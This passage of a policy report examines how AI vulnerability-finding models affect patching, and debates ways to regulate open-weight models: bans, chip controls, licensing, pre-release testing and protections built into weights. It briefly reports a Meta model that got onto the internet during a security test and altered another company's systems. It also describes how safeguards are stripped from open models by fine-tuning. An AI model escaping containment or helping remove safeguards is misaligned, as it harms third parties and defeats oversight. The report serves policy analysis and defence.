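| Writing and testing a fix | 14 | 14 |
| Releasing a new version | 14 | 14 |
| Installing it on most machines | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 218 | 159 |

Finding the flaw takes a day instead of three months, but the whole process is only about a quarter shorter. Checking and reporting take longer because the model has found thousands of other flaws, and the same people have to handle them all.

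If attackers can download a comparable model after four months, they get it about five weeks before most machines have the fix. If they have to wait seven months, most machines have the fix almost eight weeks before attackers get the model. The usual estimate of the lag in hacking ability is four to seven months, so defenders might or might not fix this flaw in time. If a flaw were checked two months later than this one, most machines would still lack the fix at seven months.

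Some real figures are close to the invented ones. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and the figure could not include the rest. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the credit-rating company Moody's that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

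AI can also help with later steps, and many Glasswing members use Mythos Preview to write patches. But The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites research by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so someone still has to review them. How soon a patch is installed still depends mostly on the kind of software, and a factory may wait for its next planned shutdown.

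A public fix also puts users who have not installed it at greater risk, because attackers can work backwards from the fix to the flaw, as a downloadable model did in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. Anthropic's policy is to publish a flaw's details 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. If a head start produces many patches but few users install them, the rest could therefore be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaws.

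### What defenders had repaired by November

The best-known measure of Glasswing's results, and one of the least flattering, comes from Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity called this "a staggering failure" and pointed out that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September.

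The dashboard that accompanies the ledger gives a much higher figure, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws known to be patched by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Much of the difference is probably due to the ledger lagging behind the repairs. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company identifies a flaw publicly only after its disclosure period ends, which can be weeks after the patch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noted the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202, and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched 208 more flaws between September and November, not 15.

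Even by the higher figure, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. In late May they had patched 97 of 1,596, or one in sixteen, according to the dashboard text that Openwall (2026) reproduced. Many more flaws had not reached maintainers. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, and the six outside firms it pays to check them had reviewed 6,376.

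The queue was also growing. In early October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported a total of over 29,000 candidates, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed. Within a month the models had added almost 9,000 candidates, while the firms had reviewed only a few hundred more. Anthropic responded with a free scanning service that sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them. This gets reports out faster, but it moves the checking from paid firms to the maintainers.

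Maintainers have to sort real vulnerabilities from mistaken or overrated reports. Daniel Stenberg rejected 19 of 34 reports about curl as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, with nine still to assess. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the flaws its outside firms reviewed were real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among flaws that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

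As Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing*, the ledger leaves out the repairs that Glasswing's members make to their own products. Those repairs are probably the larger part of the benefit. Anthropic reported in October that members had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. It also reported that people had rated more than 33,000 flaws as critical or high severity, a count that includes its own open-source scans. The company expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some members had answered its survey. Outsiders can't check these figures, and some of the verified flaws may not have been repaired.

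Mozilla's result is firmer. It fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A Palo Alto Networks release that spring contained over five times as many patches as usual. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year and credited language models for the volume. Microsoft is a Glasswing partner, but the total doesn't show how many of the flaws it found with Mythos, or how many customers have installed the fixes.

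Companies that employ engineers and control their own updates have been able to use the head start, but projects that depend on volunteers have mostly received more reports than they can handle.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders had to rush to patch two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Security researchers reported them after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Withholding Mythos could not have kept attackers from finding the flaws, because the models used in the audits were widely available.

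The researchers and PHP's developers had planned to announce the flaws and the patches together. Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that details leaked a day early. PHP released its fixes on 21 October, but attackers had first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Either the details had leaked earlier than people realised, or someone had found the flaws independently.

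Arghire also reported "mass activity" soon after the patches came out, but this referred to attempts, which may have failed. The security firm WatchTowr saw attackers trying to use both flaws but did not establish how many organisations they had broken into (Alspach, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, 2026). By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

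The outcome is encouraging, because attackers had access to the same models and some apparently knew of the flaws before the patches existed. Defenders can move quickly when a single emergency has everyone's attention. But the response was disruptive, with the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limiting access to their own sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Organisations could not respond like that to each of the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's queue.

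Five days is also too short to judge the harm. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and their owners may take months to update them or never do it. On the day SC Media UK found no mass exploitation, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another flaw that could let attackers run code and would not get an emergency patch.

### Whether the delay was long enough

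The best evidence that the delay works comes from companies like Mozilla, for which a few months was more than enough. Mozilla found and fixed hundreds of flaws in April, and Firefox updates automatically for most users. Attackers who used GLM-5.3 to search Firefox after Z.ai published the model's weights in late August would have been looking for flaws that Mozilla had already removed.

Open-source maintainers were much further behind. When GLM-5.3 came out, they had patched about 420 of the flaws Anthropic's models had found, and they then patched about 100 a month until November. At that rate, they would need more than three and a half years to patch the 4,458 flaws still outstanding. It may take less time, since many of the reports were only weeks old and some will never need a fix. Still, a few more months of delay would make little difference at that pace, and having more people to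 check and repair flaws would help more.

VulnCheck has linked 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have used only two of them. VulnCheck's Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if maintainers had repaired the flaws before attackers could use them. VulnCheck puts the share of all flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4%. At that rate, they would have exploited about six of the 442, and the difference between two and six could easily be chance.

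The delay helps defenders more with new software than with old. A company with access to the best closed model can search its code for flaws before selling it, so an attacker with a downloaded model has to look for flaws that a stronger model missed. Each new closed model renews this advantage as long as open models trail. The advantage doesn't extend to code already in use, where defenders have to work through decades of accumulated mistakes.

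### Whether wider access would have repaired more

The strongest evidence for wider access comes from Anthropic. In the spring it offered business customers Claude Security, a tool that uses its public models to search their code and suggest repairs. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws found by Anthropic's models, mostly Mythos Preview. Anthropic explained that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually need volunteers and a private reporting process. The totals also don't reflect how serious the flaws were. Still, customers fixing their own code with a weaker model patched far more flaws than maintainers did from reports of flaws found mostly by a stronger one.

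Giving more outsiders a model that finds flaws in other people's software could add to maintainers' work, because several people may report the same flaw and the maintainer has to read every report. Anthropic's ledger already contains more than 1,600 duplicates, and by September it listed 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Wider access would probably have led to repairs in more commercial software, and in more software from the sectors missing from the first group. It would have helped volunteer projects much less unless money and staff came with it.

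A company can widen access to a model without releasing its weights. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out the three tiers that replaced Glasswing's single arrangement in October. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing flaws and responding to attacks, and the next adds authorised test attacks. The highest has the fewest safeguards and is open to a small number of organisations. On a test of 50 attack tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all 50 for ordinary customers and 46 in the lowest tier. In the middle tier it refused none and completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. Anthropic could therefore help a hospital's security team with a suspicious program without also giving it a tool for breaking into networks.

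If Anthropic had offered the lowest tier in April, many more defenders could have started work six months earlier. The company may not yet have had safeguards precise enough to separate the two kinds of work. But its doubts about existing safeguards were a stronger reason to withhold Mythos Preview from the general public than from thousands of organisations whose identity it could have checked. OpenAI planned to make such checks for its own cyber model.

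Lambert's objection was more basic. In April he wrote on Interconnects that relying on one private company to secure essential infrastructure around the world was "not a tenable equilibrium". Anthropic decided who could search for flaws, which reports went out first and what the public learned about the results. Members of its scheme also depended on its relations with Washington. When the government restricted Mythos 5 on 12 June, they lost that model for at least two weeks, a noticeable part of a head start of four to seven months. OpenAI's scheme has since given defenders a second supplier, but both companies are subject to the same government.

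Lambert also asked whether organisations could adapt an open model close to Mythos to strengthen their own software. Those with the skill and hardware can now do this with GLM-5.3, and no supplier can refuse them access or switch the model off, an advantage Hugging Face found valuable in July. But attackers get the same model on the same day. An earlier open release would have helped companies that can repair their software within weeks and hurt those that need months.

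### Systems that nobody will patch

In April, Lambert asked, "What will never get fixed?" Examples include web servers that their owners have forgotten, medical scanners that hospitals can't alter, and factory controllers whose manufacturers have gone out of business. These machines will stay unpatched however long the head start is. A delay only postpones the day when attackers can search them for flaws with a better model, though a year without a break-in still benefits a hospital.

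Owners can also protect vulnerable systems without waiting for a patch. A hospital can move an old scanner to a separate network that outsiders can't reach, and a company can require a second proof of identity to log in. Anthropic recommended such measures in May because they don't depend on a patch arriving in time. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that Anthropic also began a programme with 11 firms in October to bring Claude to people who defend industrial systems. A hospital doesn't need a model like Mythos to isolate a scanner, but someone has to know the scanner is there and have the time and money to do the work.

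## Bans, testing, delays and other policies

Patches and separate networks help defenders no matter which models attackers have. Most other policies proposed in 2026 aim to keep dangerous models from attackers, or at least delay their access. The table compares the main ones.

| Policy | What it could stop | Who would bear the burden | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ban on Chinese open models | Use by companies that obey American law | Businesses that rely on cheap models | Criminals can still download the weights |
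| Duties on hosting companies | Attacks with rented models | Hosts and all their customers | Hosts in other countries |
| Controls on chips | Fast training of new models | Chinese developers, Asian data centres | Smuggling and remote rental |
| Licences for publishing weights | First release of a dangerous American model | American open-weight developers | Free-speech law |
| Mandatory tests | Release of models that fail | Developers of the strongest models | Developers outside American reach |
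| Delay before publishing weights | Attackers' access for a few weeks or months | Users who need a private copy | A rival may publish first |
| Protections inside the weights | Misuse by people who can't retrain a model | Developers | Skilled users can undo many of them |

### A ban on Chinese open models

Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions in July. Uren (2026) then wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. By 15 October it had listed none over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The Commerce Department added seven companies in November, including Megaspeed of Singapore, but because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to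 Entity List*, 2026).

A listing might not have achieved much anyway. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company goods or technology covered by American export rules, but the listing doesn't automatically stop Americans from downloading what the company publishes. Z.ai is already on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and American companies have used its models freely. Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to have any dealings with a company.

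Lambert and Amodei, who disagree about much else, both say that a ban would restrict law-abiding American businesses but not attackers. A recent case supports them: in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban on using DeepSeek would not have hindered an attacker outside the United States.

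Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that models that fail a safety test should be outlawed, though he calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea. He disputes that a ban would be futile, because attackers would have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run the models on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. He argues that a ban would push such models underground, as bans have done with stolen credit cards.

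A ban that American hosts enforced would make large models harder and more expensive for attackers to use, because most attackers have to rent the computing power to run them. It would most affect attackers with little money or skill. It would not stop a well-organised group, because people can pass weights to one another directly and hosts in other countries can offer the same model.

A government could also regulate the hosts without banning any model. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, recommends that policymakers drop export controls that don't work and pay more attention to the companies that provide access to models. Hosts could check customers' identities and look for signs of an attack. They have plenty of room to improve, since none interrupted Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox. Developers could still publish models and companies could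 still run private copies, but every customer of a host would lose some privacy.

Congress has concentrated on the government's own use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill introduced on 1 October, would forbid federal agencies to use or buy these models, Zhou reports. It would also keep agencies from buying software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. Neither had become law by mid-October.

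Such rules are easier to enforce than a general ban because the government can write them into its contracts. They protect agencies from hidden defects in a model but do nothing about attackers. The defence bill also covers "derivative models", including those substantially derived from a listed model by distillation. This could include American open models, because companies such as Thinking Machines have used Chinese models in training. A supplier may not know what its software contains. The House committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and found that Chinese open models are widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track.

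### Export controls on chips and on weights

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Joe Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one, because a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model and can't copy them like a file.

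On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting American chips from abroad. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia must now identify the end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences, and the department will decide applications case by case. Later that month, EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not appear until 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more.

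If these forecasts are right, chip controls could lengthen defenders' head start by months. But the controls can't affect models already public, and they slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones. Other open-weight developers, including American ones that face no such limits, might also release similarly capable models in the meantime.

Anthropic has also tried to stop Chinese developers from collecting its models' answers. In October it introduced measures that it says cut the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. Zhou reports that the company limits how users can edit earlier parts of a conversation, looks for accounts that collect answers in bulk, and charges for some malicious requests even when they return nothing useful. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts. David Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government intervention.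 They cost Anthropic revenue and can inconvenience honest customers, but they don't restrict anyone's right to publish a model.

Controlling the weights themselves is harder. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that in January 2025 the Biden administration created an export-control category for the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded models with published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The order against Fable 5 a year later also concerned a closed model.

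The government would have to act before publication to control open weights, because a published file is available in every country at once. Just Security objected that export controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. In a later article, Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would lead universities, start-ups and other governments to build on Chinese models.

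In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, recommended that the government not restrict open weights yet, but monitor their risks and prepare to act. The NTIA had too little evidence to justify limits. No open model at the time could hack as well as GLM-5.3, so the agency might recommend something different now.

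### Whether weights are speech

Requiring Americans to get permission before publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks a publication in advance instead of punishing harm afterwards. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment covers weights.

The argument that code is speech goes back to the 1990s, when the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled that his source code was speech because cryptographers use code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. Two other appeals courts then treated source code as speech too. One of them, in *Universal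 City Studios v. Corley* (2001), still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that these cases don't protect weights. Even experts can't read weights as they read code, and people share them mainly so that computers can run them. Rozenshtein accepts that researchers can learn from studying weights, but says the same is true of most objects. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but nobody thinks this makes padlocks speech.

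He allows that a limit on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all. In 2024 he thought this would rarely matter, because most people used models through online services. That argument became weaker in 2026, when customers lost Fable 5 overnight and Hugging Face needed a model it could run privately. Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech because they are models of expressive activity. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and choose a narrow rule.

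Even if weights are not speech, a licensing system could raise First Amendment problems. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but still classifies restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) therefore recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not the courts decide that weights are speech.

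Such protections might resemble those in film censorship law. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to uphold a ban and bear the burden of proof. A comparable rule for weights would give the government a deadline for testing a model and require it to convince a judge that publication was dangerous. The classified threshold that the president ordered in June 2026 would fit such a system badly, because a developer can't easily challenge a limit it isn't allowed to see.

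### Testing before release

In July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that a new standards body should test the most capable models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the money, and independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board.

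At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for hacking and biological risks, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would write its own secret tests so that companies couldn't train for them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country, with exemptions for weaker models from start-ups and universities.

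Hassabis called for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog partly because of open models. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous hacking abilities and far graver biological and nuclear ones. Amodei wants a government agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block unsafe models. He, Hassabis and Altman all support outside testing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

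The companies then began to organise a standards body themselves, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that they had first wanted federal oversight. A body founded by the three leading sellers of closed models would have trouble persuading open-weight developers that its tests were fair, unless outsiders controlled its board.

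Hassabis's definition of a frontier model could also exempt dangerous open models from testing. He wants the standards body to keep raising the qualifying scores as models improve. Suppose it sets the threshold at 100 points in January, when only the best closed models reach it, and raises it to 110 in July. An open model that scores 105 in July would be exempt, even though it is more capable than some of the models that needed testing in January. Open models usually trail closed ones by several months, so they could stay below a rising threshold even as they became dangerous. A fixed threshold for hacking ability would require testing for any open model that reached it.

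The White House's voluntary testing framework reviewed certain closed models for cyber risk but did not yet cover open ones, The Next Web reported in the summer. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the framework's details are secret and that some lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". MacCarthy attributes the omission of open models partly to a successful campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group. The campaign aimed to prevent restrictions on Chinese models, but he thinks it also won American open models an exemption they should not have.

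MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. He argues that it makes no sense to test the new version less thoroughly just because anyone will be able to download it. He also notes that exempting open models gives up leverage over China, whose developers want access to the American market.

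One objection to testing open models is that users can change them afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning or distillation. The comparison is weak because the developer of a closed model can watch for fine-tuning on its own service and stop it. A better answer is to test a version that the testers have tried to make dangerous. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing it in 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible at hacking and biology, and found that it still did worse than o3, one of the company's closed models.

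Testing doesn't burden ordinary users, and most developers would be exempt. Plans for dealing with accidents are harder to apply to open models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California's new proposals include emergency shutdowns. A closed developer could obey a shutdown order within minutes, as Anthropic more or less did in June, but nobody could shut down every private copy of an open model.

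### Z.ai's two-week delay

GLM-5.3 was the first prominent open model released in stages because of its hacking skill. Chosen security partners examined it during a two-week delay in August 2026.

The review did not prevent the release of GLM-5.3 with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards, even if the partners' findings led to some changes. According to the House committees, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that includes CAISI, identified it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. Anthropic and Epoch AI later tested the model and met little resistance from its safeguards.

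The delay may still have helped the partners find and repair flaws in their own software. But it lasted two weeks, about as long as maintainers took on average to patch serious flaws found by Mythos Preview, and installing patches can take months. To protect most users, a delay would have to last several months or begin only after the partners had reported what they found.

A longer delay in releasing weights wouldn't necessarily ruin an open-weight developer, which could sell access to the model while nobody else can host it, as Moonshot could with K3.1 Pro. The delay would hurt customers who can't send their data to an outside company, and hosts that want to offer the model. Developers would find it harder to keep delaying if they were competing to publish first, because a company that waited could lose users to one that didn't.

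A staged release can prevent harm only if the developer is prepared to stop it. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered release, under which Z.ai would have said in advance which result would keep the weights private.

### Protections inside the weights

A developer could publish even a capable model more safely if users couldn't easily restore its dangerous skills. Ordinary refusal training doesn't prevent users from doing this. The House committees put the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing, and MacCarthy writes that removing safeguards from some models takes minutes.

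One alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did not harm the models' other abilities, and the models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example through a search tool.

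Another approach changes a finished model so that retraining it for harmful purposes fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) soon showed that small changes to the attack could defeat such protections. An attacker can keep trying methods on a private copy and needs only one to work.

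Modular training, which Amodei mentioned in July, is meant to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the model. The developer can remove that part from the published weights and keep it for vetted customers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method and found that restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common method of making a finished model forget. The experiment used small models, so it is weak evidence about one the size of K3.

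All three approaches are better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can filter out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good coding model. But if hacking skill comes from general coding skill, as Lambert and AISI suspect, there may be no separate text to filter out or part of the model to delete. These methods might remove knowledge of particular attack techniques, but an attacker could supply that knowledge in a prompt.

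### China's choices

Beijing, unlike Washington, could stop the strongest Chinese open models before anyone downloads them. Because it did not stop DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, Graham Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not regard them as an unacceptable risk.

In a July speech, President Xi called for openness and sharing, but also for security, "controllability" and better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks people who saw the speech as a simple endorsement of open weights overlooked the calls for security and control. Under Chinese law, officials must similarly give equal weight to development and security. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

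Open release has served China well so far. It wins goodwill and customers abroad, helps start-ups attract money and talent, and undercuts expensive American models. Chinese companies also lack the chips to run the models, and open release lets others supply them. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the government already watches what people do online and the best models need costly hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change it. Uren also doubts that Beijing will tolerate increasingly powerful hacking models for long.

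In October China's commerce ministry proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

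The draft therefore appears to leave existing open models alone while giving officials a say over new ones. If officials granted licences routinely, little would change, but Beijing could also use the procedure to delay or refuse a model. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses what losing open weights would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI on its own terms. A government that chose Chinese models because Washington might cut off American ones would keep the copies it had but depend on Beijing for better ones.

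In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Simon Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to offer an alternative to Chinese models by making safer open models a national priority. The House committees titled their first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative". Reflection AI released its first open model, Beam, in early October, and Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company. American models would give customers another supplier and might have better protections, but attackers would still have access to Chinese models.

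### Where the camps agree

Lambert, Amodei, Uren and MacCarthy all reject a general ban on open models. They also agree that the danger comes from particular abilities, so a rule about hacking ability makes more sense than one about openness. Even Lambert was willing to consider regulating that one ability, and the companies that signed the July letter support evaluation.

Several of them also think limits on open models need China's cooperation. Lambert saw no prospect of a global agreement, but Amodei and MacCarthy were more hopeful. MacCarthy suggested starting with the US-China safety talks planned for September and keeping any agreement narrow and technical so that it could survive disputes over trade and chips.

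Participants in the dispute disagree most about what should happen when an open model fails a test. MacCarthy would outlaw such a model, and Hassabis would eventually keep it off the American market, while Amodei and the signatories of the July letter have left the question open. Lambert objects that an American developer would have to withhold its model while a Chinese developer could still publish an equally capable one. This objection would remain even if everyone accepted the test.
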